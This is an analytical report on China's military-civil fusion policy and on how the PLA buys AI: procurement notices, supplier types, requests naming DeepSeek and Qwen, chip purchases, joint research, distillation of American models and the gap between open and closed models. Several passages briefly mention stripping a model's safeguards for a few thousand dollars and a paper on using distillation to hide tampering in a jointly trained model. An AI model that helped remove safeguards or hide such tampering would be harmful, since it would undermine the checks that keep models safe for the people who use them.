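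CSET's *Universities and the Chinese Defense Technology Workforce* found that the vast majority of China's civilian universities appear to have at least some connection to the defence industry. ASPI's *The 2025 expansion* (2025) describes an Australian database that covers more than 180 Chinese universities and examines 60 high-risk institutions in depth. Because "some connection" can mean as little as companies recruiting on campus, the list of 60 is more useful to anyone deciding whether to work with a Chinese laboratory.

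One formal connection is "joint construction", in which several government bodies share responsibility for a university. The practice began in Guangdong province in the early 1990s as a way to improve universities, and SASTIND has used it, as have ministries of health and agriculture. According to a study that Murphy cites, SASTIND was involved in only four of the 39 universities that central bodies and local governments were jointly running in 2011. The Australian database shows SASTIND signing an average of eight or nine agreements a year from 2010 to 2019. The two counts may cover different kinds of agreement, but Murphy thinks SASTIND's role did grow, probably because of military-civil fusion.

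### Underwater drones and command software

The evidence linking funding to military use is most nearly complete for Harbin Engineering University. In 2007, the Chinese Navy, the Ministry of Education, Heilongjiang province and SASTIND's predecessor agreed to develop the university jointly. It is now the only one of the Seven Sons that publishes heavily on marine engineering and oceanography, and its website lists 59 research institutes. In 2023 or 2024 it won a PLA contract for a model to reorganize the mission of an underwater drone swarm.

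The university therefore has naval backing, published research on the sea and a military order for maritime AI. The evidence ends with the award notice, and that notice does not show which papers the researchers drew on, whether the model worked, or whether the Navy ever put it on a drone.

The private search and AI company Baidu reportedly set up a joint laboratory for "intelligent command and control" with the 28th Research Institute of China Electronics Technology Group (The Diplomat, *At the Nexus of Military-Civil Fusion and Technological Innovation in China*, 2021). The partners planned to work on big data, cloud computing and AI. The institute, also known as the Nanjing Research Institute of Electronic Engineering, advertises software that combines information for military decision-making. The institute won five of the PLA's AI contracts in 2023 and 2024, including one worth $5.1 million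 to build a system from large sets of data.

It is unclear whether Baidu's methods are in that system. The subjects match, and the laboratory would have been a natural way to pass the methods on. But the institute has built command systems for decades and may have used its own software. Or the laboratory may have produced little, since companies and officials often announce partnerships with more enthusiasm than they later show in running them.

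### Military-civil fusion from Deng to Xi

Chinese leaders have tried to connect the civilian and defence economies since the end of the Mao era, but the direction in which they wanted technology to flow has changed. In 1978, Deng Xiaoping introduced "civil-military integration", which encouraged arms factories to make civilian goods. This was a policy of spin-off, as the term is used for American technology. The government put economic growth first and drastically cut funding for strategic weapons research.

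President Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, although the phrase had circulated earlier. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015 and in January 2017 created a party commission to direct it. Xi wants both the civilian and military sectors to benefit, but for AI the main aim is "spin-on", the use of civilian research and private companies to strengthen the PLA. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, told universities and research institutes to take a larger part in weapons research. Its national AI plan of the same year made military-civil fusion one of six main tasks.

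Chinese officials now use the phrase "military-civil fusion" less in public. McFaul and colleagues say the reasons are unclear but that the goals have not changed. One plausible reason is that the phrase had become a liability abroad. In May 2020, President Trump suspended entry for many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that supported the strategy. After that, Chinese universities had little to gain from advertising their part in the strategy.

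In 2023, Xi began to promote "integrated national strategic systems and capabilities" instead of military-civil fusion. Cheung considers the new concept broader, because it covers reserves, infrastructure and supply chains as well as technology, but adds that very little is public about how it works. The older phrase still appears in the 2023 official description of the Central Science and Technology Commission's duties.

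The two defence chapters of the current five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, do not use it. They still order much the same things, according to EUCLERA's translation of the *15th Five-Year Plan*. Officials are to improve the channel through which the military adopts advanced civilian research, bring military and civilian standards closer together, and get better reports of what the armed forces need. The plan also calls for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat forces" and better use of data, and promises to improve military procurement. The two chapters give no budget or deadline for any of this.

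The government's main AI policy, the "AI Plus" initiative of August 2025, focuses on civilian fields such as science, industry and public services. It could still help the PLA by giving more engineers and companies experience with AI, as would follow from Ding's argument about spreading technology widely.

### Does fusion work?

Cheung describes a highly capable system that combines party control with the power to mobilize people and money across a huge economy. It has worked for some weapons. After American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, China's leaders started the 995 programme to develop weapons that could keep American forces at a distance. Its projects included anti-ship ballistic missiles, anti-satellite weapons and stealth fighters, and China has since built all three. But in that case the leaders knew what they wanted, and the PLA and the established weapons industry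 carried out the work.

AI is harder for this system to supply because much of the expertise lies outside the state conglomerates. *Chinese Sputnik Moments?* (2026), an analysis of almost 14 million Chinese patent publications, found that universities play a much greater role than state-owned companies or government facilities in technologies the Pentagon considers critical. Yet state conglomerates lead the list of the PLA's AI suppliers. Patents are an imperfect measure of useful invention, but this mismatch may help explain why Chinese leaders think they need military-civil fusion.

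In 2018, a Chinese newspaper identified 35 technologies for which the country depended on foreigners, and a 2023 review by Chinese media cut the list to 14. Even if that review was right, a country can learn to make its own steel or software without getting better at moving university research into its army. Advanced chips remain a problem for both self-reliance and military use. Cheung cites a Chinese assessment that integrated circuits would still lag behind the world's leaders in 2030.

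Sceptics think foreigners have mistaken an ambition for an achievement. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, argues that the strategy was far from complete and that Chinese leaders talked about it so forcefully because reform was too slow. The new five-year plan's order to improve the channel to the military could also be a sign of slow progress, but it is weak evidence, because governments also order improvements to systems that already work. Congress tells the Pentagon to buy technology faster almost every year, even though the Pentagon already buys a good deal of it.

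Kania (2023), in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, takes a position between the two. She thinks fusion could matter a great deal in new fields such as space, cyberspace and AI, though she does not expect it to be seamless. This is sensible, since no conglomerate has had decades to build a monopoly in language models, as one might have in missiles or radars.

The obstacles that sceptics point to are real, but they do not all affect AI in the same way. Secrecy makes it hard for newcomers to learn what the PLA needs, and companies and universities must obtain a credential before they can do classified work. Many universities have done so, but the requirement still favours organisations with the staff and patience for the paperwork.

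Incentives have been a deeper problem. For decades the PLA generally paid suppliers their costs plus a 5% profit, so a firm that found a cheaper way to build something also reduced its profit. Officials have been changing these rules, and fusion seems to have affected company spending. *China's distinctive civil–military integration policy and firm innovation* compares similar firms before and after the 2015 strategy and found that the strategy made them invest more in research and development. The finding does not show that the PLA got better equipment.

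State-owned firms also lead the government's two dozen new "innovation consortia." Cheung counts the consortia among the system's strengths because they bring universities and private companies together on important technologies. Their leadership by state-owned firms may help with projects that need a factory and a lot of money, but a small AI company may reasonably worry that the lead firm will take the best part of the work. Cheung also reports that many scientists resent the science ministry because officials with limited expertise control their funding.

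Much of the disagreement comes from what people count as military-civil fusion. The Seven Sons have served the arms industry since long before Hu or Xi, so a contract for Harbin Engineering University mostly shows that the older system still works. Contracts for private companies and ordinary universities are better evidence of change. McFaul and colleagues found many of these, but warned that fusion policy may not have caused them. The sceptics of 2021 now seem too pessimistic about the PLA's ability to find new AI suppliers, though they may still be right that getting units to use the products is much harder.

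### Corruption in the equipment and missile forces

The most serious corruption cases involve the people who choose and operate China's weapons. In July 2023, the Equipment Development Department publicly asked for reports of corrupt procurement going back to October 2017. Li Shangfu, who had run the department for most of that period, was by then defence minister. He lost that post in October 2023, and the party expelled him in June 2024 for taking and giving bribes. On the same day, it expelled Wei Fenghe, a former defence minister and former commander of the Rocket Force. This force operates China's land-based missiles, including most of its nuclear ones. Xi had replaced its two top officers in summer 2023.

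In January 2026, the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the PLA's most senior general, who had run the equipment department before Li. By October, five of the seven members of the Central Military Commission had lost their posts, according to InternetUA. Not all of these cases were about bribery. Official commentary on Zhang focused on disloyalty to Xi, so the number of fallen generals is probably higher than the number who were stealing.

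Investigators targeted two successive heads of the department that buys the PLA's weapons. An official who takes bribes may choose the supplier who pays over the one with the better product, which would undermine the competition that military-civil fusion needs. Corruption can also lead to defective equipment. Press reports in early 2024 cited American intelligence assessments that some Chinese missiles contained water instead of fuel and that some silo lids did not work properly.

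The PLA kept expanding despite the corruption. During those years, it built the world's largest navy by number of ships and hundreds of missile silos. Bribery can make weapons worse and more expensive, but the state can still buy many of them.

The purges could also harm the PLA's adoption of AI by making officers afraid to approve contracts with unfamiliar companies. Any such fear did not stop the PLA from ordering more, since it published more AI contract awards in the last eight months of 2024 than in the same months of 2023. The increase does not show whether the officers chose better suppliers than their predecessors had.

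## How the Chinese military buys AI

The PLA publishes many of its requests and contract awards online, and foreign researchers use these notices to work out what AI it wants and who supplies it. AI is a small part of this buying. *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025), by the data company Datenna, draws on more than 850,000 PLA procurement records since 2020 and identifies 1,617 tenders that use the Chinese words for "smart" or "intelligence". Classified purchases do not appear in the public records.

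### From a request to follow-on work

A purchase usually begins when a PLA unit, academy or laboratory publishes a request. The buyer may first announce only that it intends to buy, and later invite bids in an open tender or ask companies for quotations. It specifies what the product must do, the deadline and who may bid. Many requests require a company to have operated for at least three years, and many require Chinese technology. Secret work also requires a security credential.

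Suppliers then submit prices and proposals. After choosing a supplier, the buyer publishes a winning-bid notice listing the product, the winner, up to three of the bidders and usually the price. If the buyer decides that only one supplier is suitable, it publishes a sole-source notice instead.

The public record often ends there. A company that delivers a small contract well may get more work by invitation, without a public notice, and McFaul and colleagues write that such work can be more profitable than civilian sales. Their evidence, a Chinese blog post for would-be suppliers, is thin. If the claim is right, it would help explain why 3,789 organizations bid for AI contracts in two years, although most of the contracts were small. It would also mean that a project can disappear from the public record just when the PLA starts to take it seriously.

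### Who wins the contracts

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related awards from 2023 and 2024. They searched a much larger set for keywords, had a language model classify the results separately, and checked by hand where the two methods disagreed. Their broad definition of AI includes language models and target recognition, but also drones, virtual-reality trainers, specialized chips and data labelling. The notices list 1,560 winners. The 2,090 notices that include a price total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000.

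The researchers then looked up the 338 organizations that had won at least two contracts, counting subsidiaries' contracts toward their parent companies, and sorted them by the ownership each one reports. A "nontraditional vendor" is a company that reports no state ownership.

| Type of supplier | Organizations | Contracts | Total known value | Average value | Contracts with no price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
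| State-owned firms | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 | 21% |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 | 22% |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 | 36% |

The first two figures for state-owned firms are calculations from the study's other numbers.

Nontraditional vendors won the most contracts, but state firms won about 63% of the money in the table. China Electronics Technology Group won 90 contracts, more than any other state firm. Research institutes inside the state firms won $132.9 million, more than all the nontraditional vendors together. Among research institutions, the Chinese Academy of Sciences won 92 contracts and the Seven Sons of National Defence won 114. The other 217 contracts went to a wider group, including 15 to Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which is civilian. (The study gives this remainder as 224, but its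 own totals leave 217.)

The nontraditional vendors are mostly young and small. Two-thirds started after 2010, and at least 208 of the 243 have less than $10 million in registered capital, the sum a company's owners have committed to invest. The most successful, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, including one for speech processing and translation. Sichuan Tengden, which started in 2016, won six. It also sold the PLA Rocket Force the TB-001, a combat drone that has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. The sale is one of the first known cases of a company outside the state conglomerates supplying the PLA with a complete military system.

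"Nontraditional" vendors can still have ties to the state. Tengden's founder had been deputy director of a state aircraft design institute, and two regional governments invested heavily in the company. The study relies on what firms disclose, and McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that many of these vendors almost certainly have informal or hidden state ties.

The table also leaves out 1,222 organizations that won only one contract each. They account for about 43% of awards, and nobody has sorted them by ownership. Many are probably small companies, in which case nontraditional vendors won a larger share of the public contracts than the table suggests. Including secret contracts could raise the state conglomerates' share, because they have done most of China's sensitive weapons work.

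Each of the three types of supplier won just over 60% of the contracts it bid for. McFaul and colleagues say this challenges the idea that state firms face little competition. This evidence is weak because each notice lists at most three bidders and the calculation covers only organizations that won at least twice. It would leave out a start-up that bid ten times and never won, even if the competition was unfair.

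Buying increased during the period. The PLA published 1,039 AI award notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of 20%, although the study reports 16%. The total value rose 12.5%, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million. Some notices from January to April 2023 are missing, so the two full years are not comparable.

### Private suppliers in 2020

Private companies were selling AI to the PLA well before 2023. In 2021, CSET, the Georgetown research centre that also published the study by McFaul and colleagues, examined 343 contracts for AI equipment from a sample of more than 66,000 procurement records published in 2020. Most of the 273 suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010. The PLA mainly bought AI for intelligence analysis, predicting when equipment would need repair, information warfare, and navigation and target recognition in autonomous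 vehicles.

The newer study counts eight times as many purchases as the older one, but it covers two years instead of part of one and includes services as well as equipment, so the difference doesn't measure growth. CSET estimated in 2021 that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, about as much as the American military. The prices in the newer set of notices total only about $270 million a year. The first figure estimates all AI spending, while the second includes only published prices, so the difference is not evidence that spending fell.

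About 1.9% of the PLA's public contracts from April to November 2020 involved AI or autonomy, a modest share given that its leaders describe AI as the future of war.

### From a university contract to a drone

Tsinghua University in Beijing is a civilian university and one of the world's leading centres of AI research. It won seven of the PLA's AI contracts in 2023 and 2024, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones. That contract's title also contains a word that McFaul and colleagues translate as "adversarial".

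A drone usually finds targets with a recognition program trained on labelled pictures. Such a program can do well on familiar pictures and badly on new ones, as Gupta and colleagues' warship detector did. Photographing every kind of vehicle in every kind of weather and camouflage would take years. It is quicker to place artificial vehicles in a simulated landscape and test the program on them. Engineers can then count what it misses, add those cases to its training, and test it again.

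McFaul and colleagues think the Tsinghua project may help the PLA stress-test drone targeting in roughly this way. That fits the project's title, but the Chinese word for "adversarial" also means "confrontation" in general, so the software could instead be for exercises against an opponent, or for making decoys that fool an opponent's drones. In each case the purpose is military, and the work is closer to a prototype than to basic research. The award notice does not show whether Tsinghua delivered the software or whether any drone unit uses it.

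A civilian company could use nearly the same software to test a delivery drone, so a foreign university that worked with the researchers might see nothing military in it. A university's reputation can also mislead. The Australian database of Chinese universities rated East China Normal University "low risk", but the university won five contracts, including one for software that maps the surroundings of unmanned platforms. Eight of the 51 universities that won at least two contracts were not in the database.

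### What the PLA asks for

Requests contain much more detail than award notices. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. It focuses on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and leaves most robots, vehicles and satellites for later studies.

Many of the requests are for software that combines data from many sources so commanders can decide faster. The PLA particularly wants decision-support systems, which gather and rank information, targets or options for a human commander. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Other buyers wanted to predict unrest and political crises from news, social media and business data.

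In targeting, the PLA mostly wanted help finding, identifying and tracking targets, and only a few requests were for assessing damage after a strike. It made many requests for ways to recognize submarines by sonar. It also wanted models of ocean noise, salinity and temperature, which all affect sonar. Temperature and salinity change the speed of sound and bend its path, so a sonar operator who does not know them may look for a submarine in the wrong place. Better sonar could weaken one of the main American advantages in a war over Taiwan.

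Other requests were for systems to track satellites, translate Ukrainian documents, forecast fog at sea and guard bases. One base-security request included over 1,000 cameras, more than 250 drones and over 130 pairs of translation glasses. Another buyer wanted a system to make "deepfakes" (convincing false video and audio), with a library of source material in at least ten languages. The PLA also ordered software to detect deepfakes.

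Most budgets were small, and many suppliers had only three to six months to deliver after signing a contract. None of the requests was for a major weapon. Probasco and colleagues infer that the PLA is trying many ideas cheaply and expects some to fail. This is plausible for new algorithms, but a three-month deadline is also normal for a buyer who wants cameras that a company already makes. The rule that bidders must have operated for three years also limits this experimentation by excluding the newest companies.

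None of this shows what the PLA can do. A unit can ask for a system that nobody knows how to build yet, as DARPA did with its "smart camera". The company that wins the contract may fail to build the system, or soldiers may prefer their old equipment to the new system. Probasco and colleagues say they do not know how well the requested systems work or whether the PLA adopted them.

Dividing the 2,857 awards by the 9,000 requests would not give a success rate, because the PLA may publish several notices about one project and some award notices are missing. The requests are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues do not identify the ones they quote, so outsiders cannot easily check their interpretation. They also warn that some requests may not involve AI. For example, an "algorithm" for following a satellite may be ordinary orbital mechanics.

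### DeepSeek and other Chinese models

More recent requests often name a particular language model. The PLA can use many of the best Chinese models without asking their makers, because they are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. A contractor installs the model on servers inside a closed military network, connects it to the unit's documents and may train it further. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models the PLA names most often, could not set conditions on this use, as Anthropic tried to do with the Pentagon, and might not know about it.

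Users can also remove a model's safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese models jointly with the House committee on China, estimates that doing this to a new model from the developer Zhipu costs a few thousand dollars in computing. The PLA therefore has little need to negotiate with developers over what their models refuse to do.

In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe several requests for DeepSeek. In March 2025, a unit in Anhui province wanted to connect it to a cyber range (a closed network for practising attacks and defence) for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". That August, another unit wanted it to translate, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Other buyers wanted it to help command groups of unmanned vehicles and to support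 propaganda.

The PLA seeks AI models from several developers. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), the House committees found an October 2024 request to run Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network. In January 2026 the PLA sought servers for a command system that would use both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models. Another buyer wanted DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax's models to work without internet access. A medical request allowed either DeepSeek or Qwen, which suggests that some buyers regard the models as interchangeable.

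The committees also cite a July notice for a cyber range that uses the same two phrases about attack and penetration. This notice may be for a later stage of the Anhui project, so a count of notices could include the same project twice.

Estimates of the number of DeepSeek requests vary. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), written for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, reports dozens in six months. Taiwan News (2025) reported in the autumn that Reuters had counted about a dozen tenders from PLA-affiliated organizations that year and could not verify all the ones Jamestown had seen. Either number is small compared with the thousands of AI requests in the Georgetown data, but large for a company that most people had not heard of before 2025.

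Private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts that Cheung and Lau identified. One of the biggest contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a hardware company that is eligible for classified work and builds its computers mainly around Huawei processors. The buyer of a "DeepSeek" system may be paying mostly for servers and installation, since the model is free. Buying DeepSeek's models through an older company also gets around the three-year rule, since DeepSeek started only in 2023.

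Some links between the PLA and the developers may be closer. The House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber-intelligence bureau had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and Zhipu, but did not report what the visitors discussed. PLA researchers have also trained models on the outputs of American models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

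PLA experts disagree about how useful DeepSeek is. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology praise it for needing less computing power and running on Chinese chips. Another group of supporters says it is about an eighth the size of GPT-4 and could run on a drone. But OpenAI never published GPT-4's size, and the full DeepSeek models are far too big for a small drone, so the claim about drones can only apply to cut-down versions. Experts at the PLA's artillery academy are more cautious. They consider DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small vehicles and recommend V3 as more compact, although it sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. R1 and V3 have the same number of parameters. This mistake suggests that some PLA experts were still learning about the models they were recommending.

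### Chips

The United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, but the PLA still requests them. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory requested sixteen restricted Nvidia H100 chips to run a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 32 billion, for research on infrared and electromagnetic signatures. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the larger model needs about 140 gigabytes of memory. An H100 has 80, so two chips can run it. Sixteen would serve many users or allow some further training, but building a leading model from scratch takes thousands of chips.

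PLA units can also rent computing power. In July 2024, one unit asked for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer and required the supplier to have Nvidia V100 or A100 chips.

Some restricted chips still reach Chinese buyers. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), by the American investigative group C4ADS, reports that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 of them, for about $1.7 million, between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. Not all were for military work, although C4ADS says the institutions' academic status obscured ties to military and intelligence bodies. That is enough chips for several laboratories to run experiments, but far fewer than a commercial data centre uses.

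Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips. The requests show that some PLA buyers want them anyway, while others insist on domestic technology. The Taipei Times (2025) says Reuters found both demand for Huawei chips and use of them by PLA affiliates. Buying Chinese chips avoids American export controls and possible tampering, but may mean accepting slower hardware.

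McFaul and Bresnick argue that export controls also limit the PLA indirectly. Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, not the government, train China's best models, so if a chip shortage slows these companies, the PLA gets its next model later. The argument is persuasive for future models, but the PLA would keep those it has already downloaded, and a sonar classifier or a translation tool may run well on older chips. McFaul and Bresnick published it shortly before a congressional committee was due to discuss tighter controls. The Trump administration was loosening them, and in December 2025 had opened a route for Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under licence.

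### Data and political control

A language model can learn to translate or write reports from public text, but there is no comparable public collection of American submarine recordings. In many of its requests, the PLA is trying to collect or store such data. Some buyers needed extra storage and computing just to map normal conditions in the sea, which a detector has to learn before it can recognize anything unusual.

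China last fought a major war in 1979, so the PLA has little combat data of its own. Patrols and exercises supply some data, and software such as Tsinghua's can simulate more. But a program trained on simulated targets may do badly against real ones. According to Cheung and Lau, Chinese defence institutes have complained that tests of DeepSeek used small samples and that its results were hard to reproduce when networks were under stress.

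Chinese leaders have also long doubted their officers' judgment, and Probasco and colleagues think this is one reason the PLA wants decision-support systems so much. Yet the party does not want to hand command to a machine. The PLA's newspaper has promised for years that AI will not replace commanders, but Lim (2026) doubts that the military can keep the promise in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*.

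The two aims are hard to combine. An officer may formally have the last word, but superiors bought the software because they distrust officers, so overruling it would be a career risk, especially during the purges. Other officers may avoid using it so that nobody can blame them for its mistakes. Either deferring to the software or avoiding it would make it less useful than it looked in a test.

The PLA also buys AI for political control. One buyer wanted to screen the online activity of thousands of people for gambling, gaming and the use of VPNs, which can get around China's internet censorship. Probasco and colleagues think these people may have been PLA personnel.

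## How one country's AI research reaches the other's military

Some of the research behind the PLA's AI comes from American universities and companies, and American researchers use Chinese work too. Research passes between the two countries through published papers and code, joint projects partly funded by US federal grants, open-weight models, and distillation (training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one). There is much more evidence about the flow towards China, partly because congressional committees and Washington think tanks investigate it and publish their findings.

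### Papers, code and people

A good machine learning paper describes a method in enough detail for another skilled team to rebuild it, and many authors also release their code. Kyle Dotterrer, an Army research scientist writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, notes that companies openly published even the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Researchers posted about 12,500 AI papers on the main preprint server in 2021 and nearly 45,000 in 2025.

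Published papers are probably the widest channel from one country's AI research to the other's military, and the hardest to trace, because nobody records who reads them. A PLA engineer who cites an American method knew about it but may not have needed it.

Americans also use Chinese research. Gupta and colleagues' warship detector, for example, probably used pictures from Chinese research. In Nextgov's *China's AI surge exposes America's blind spot*, Jürgen Wastl of the research-data company Digital Science writes that China now produces more AI research than the United States, the European Union and Britain combined. But China has restricted foreign access to its largest database of academic papers, so the exchange is not equally open.

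Papers also leave out much practical knowledge, such as which approaches failed. A case from outside AI shows how much one person might pass on. In 2006, a Duke University laboratory with Air Force funding built a prototype "invisibility cloak" that deflected microwaves. A Chinese doctoral student on the project encouraged collaboration with a laboratory in China and, according to congressional investigators, allegedly shared proprietary research. By 2018, Chinese state media were reporting mass production of similar materials for stealth. The investigators infer that China's J-20 fighter probably uses them.

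China now depends less on knowledge that people bring back from abroad. Dotterrer cites a survey in which the share of top AI researchers working at American institutions fell from 59% in 2019 to 42% in 2022, while China's share rose from 11% to 28%. Almost half of DeepSeek R1's authors had studied only in China.

### Joint research with Pentagon money

The fullest recent count of joint research is in *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), an investigation by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Committee staff searched publication databases for papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that acknowledged Pentagon funding or support and had Chinese partners. They then checked the Chinese institutions and co-authors, mostly in Chinese-language sources, for ties to the arms industry or the security services. Their definition of such ties includes links to the PLA, the Seven Sons of National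 Defence, universities that SASTIND helps to run, defence-designated laboratories and the state conglomerates.

The committee's report counts about 1,400 papers, of which just over 700 had a defence-linked partner. The committee's press release, *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025), puts the number with such a partner at about 800. The figures for grants differ even more. The report counts over 300, whereas the news agency AP, in *Pentagon-funded research at colleges has aided the Chinese military*, gives about 700, worth more than $2.5 billion.

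The $2.5 billion is a poor measure of what the Pentagon spent on joint work. It comes to almost $1.8 million a paper, far more than most papers cost. The total probably includes the full value of each grant, and a grant may pay for years of research with no Chinese partner. The papers also range from alloys to neuroscience, so not all of them are AI research.

An earlier investigation by the same committee found more than 8,800 papers with Pentagon funding and Chinese co-authors from 2014 to 2024, according to NTD's *China Exploits US-Funded Research to Boost Military, Report Says*. That is about 800 a year, compared with 700 in the later count, so joint research had not fallen much. More than 2,000 papers in the earlier count, just under a quarter, had defence-linked co-authors. The share in the later count is about half, but closer checking of the Chinese partners may account for some of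 the increase.

One of the report's examples is a 2025 AI paper by researchers at the University of Texas at Austin and Arizona State University, with colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Beihang University, one of the Seven Sons. The paper is about Markov decision processes, which are mathematical models of choosing one action after another when the results are partly random. Both a delivery robot and an air-defence system could use them. A Navy grant for "Attack-Resilient Mission Planning for Swarms of Autonomous Systems" supported the work. The Army and NASA also contributed, and the committee thinks NASA's part may have broken a law that restricts the agency's cooperation with China.

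The grant's title leaves little doubt about what the Navy wanted. It is much less clear what the PLA gained, because anyone in China could read the finished paper, whether or not it had a Chinese co-author. Co-authorship does not show that a result reached a weapon, or that China would have lacked the result otherwise. The Americans may have learned as much as their partners did. A university such as Shanghai Jiao Tong also does much civilian research, so its ties to SASTIND are little evidence about the purpose of any one project.

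Still, a co-author can learn more than a reader, especially about techniques that are hard to write down. The committee's best evidence of a real gain is a document attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering. According to the document, a 12-year partnership with an American professor who had worked on Pentagon-funded research helped China develop materials for advanced weapons. But officials who praise a partnership may exaggerate its results, and this one was about materials, where practical laboratory skill probably matters more than in theoretical AI.

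### ChatBIT

An open-weight model gives its users much more than a paper does, because its developer has already paid for the training. The best-known military example is ChatBIT, which six Chinese researchers described in a June 2024 paper. Some of them worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's main research body. Reuters reported on the paper that November.

The researchers built ChatBIT from an early 13-billion-parameter version of Llama, a model from the American company Meta. They trained it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue so that it could process intelligence and answer questions to help commanders make decisions. They wrote that ChatBIT did better than some models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not say how they measured this or whether any military unit used it.

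Meta's licence for Llama prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce this once people had downloaded the model. Meta told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorized and that a single outdated American model was irrelevant when China was investing so heavily in AI. A few days later, Meta announced that American defence agencies and contractors could use Llama.

Joelle Pineau, then a research executive at Meta, doubted that the PLA researchers had achieved much and called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the data used to train most models. That comparison is a little unfair, since adapting an existing model takes far less data than building one. But a model of ChatBIT's size was weak even in 2024. ChatBIT is good evidence that PLA researchers could use an American model without permission, but there is no public evidence that it helped a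 commander.

The PLA has less reason to use Llama now. It has named DeepSeek, Qwen and other Chinese models in recent requests, and these models are better than the version of Llama used to build ChatBIT.

### Distillation

Distillation lets a developer learn from a model without having its weights. The developer sends questions to the stronger model, the "teacher", and uses its answers to train a "student". Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, gives Google's smaller Gemini Flash models as an example. American companies object when a competitor distills their models in violation of their terms of service.

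In early 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported that Chinese companies were distilling their models. Anthropic gave the most detail, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. In April, the White House alleged "industrial-scale campaigns" of distillation.

Some PLA researchers use the method too. In July 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, some of which the Jamestown Foundation had compiled, and found military researchers using American models to train their own. Sunny Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, published Jamestown's account. (Cheung also co-wrote the foundation's study of DeepSeek requests.)

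In the clearest case, members of a PLA unit used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to train smaller models that summarize computer code. They reported no significant difference between the smaller models' summaries and GPT-3.5's. Cheung thinks the unit may belong to the Rocket Force, whereas Reuters placed it in military intelligence. Researchers at Xidian University worked with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, China's paramilitary force. They asked an OpenAI model for eight answers to each question, corrected the weaker ones by hand, and used the results as training data. Researchers at the North University of China, which grew out of the arms industry, used Claude to train a program for monitoring social media.

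Other papers in the collection are weaker evidence. One describes using distillation to hide tampering in a model that several parties train together, which is a security problem but not a way of copying an American model. In another, PLA researchers distilled several models to practise attacking them, but Cheung does not say whether any were American. Cheung cites a test in which Qwen-Max's answers identified it as Claude and DeepSeek-V3's named OpenAI as its maker. Those answers are suspicious, but a model can also learn such phrases from the many chatbot answers on the internet.

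The distilled model in the code experiment learned to summarize code, but there is no reason to think it matched GPT-3.5 at anything else. An American chatbot's answers also cannot provide the sonar recordings and other military data that the PLA lacks. Toner emphasizes that distillation cannot be used to steal a whole model and is only one part of training. She thinks it helps Chinese developers but is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up with American ones. Cheung also says its role is "not decisive". But the PLA may now be able to do more than the papers show, because Chinese journals often take one or two years to publish an experiment.

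The indirect route is probably more important. If a Chinese company improves a commercial model by distilling an American one and then releases the weights, any PLA unit can download the result without an American account or any skill in distillation. Public information doesn't show how much of such a model's capability comes from American models' outputs and how much from its developers' own work.

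### A lead of about three months

Both kinds of leakage matter less if Chinese developers can soon match American models anyway. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that it was then 93 days behind the best public closed models.

Raschka used an index that combines many tests and, for each open model, looked for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. Kimi scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Kimi's weights were released on 4 November, and another 29 days had passed since that release. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

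Other measures give a somewhat longer lead. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. An earlier analysis on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, so the longer gap may be a better estimate for unfamiliar military work. American companies also have unreleased models, which Raschka could not include.

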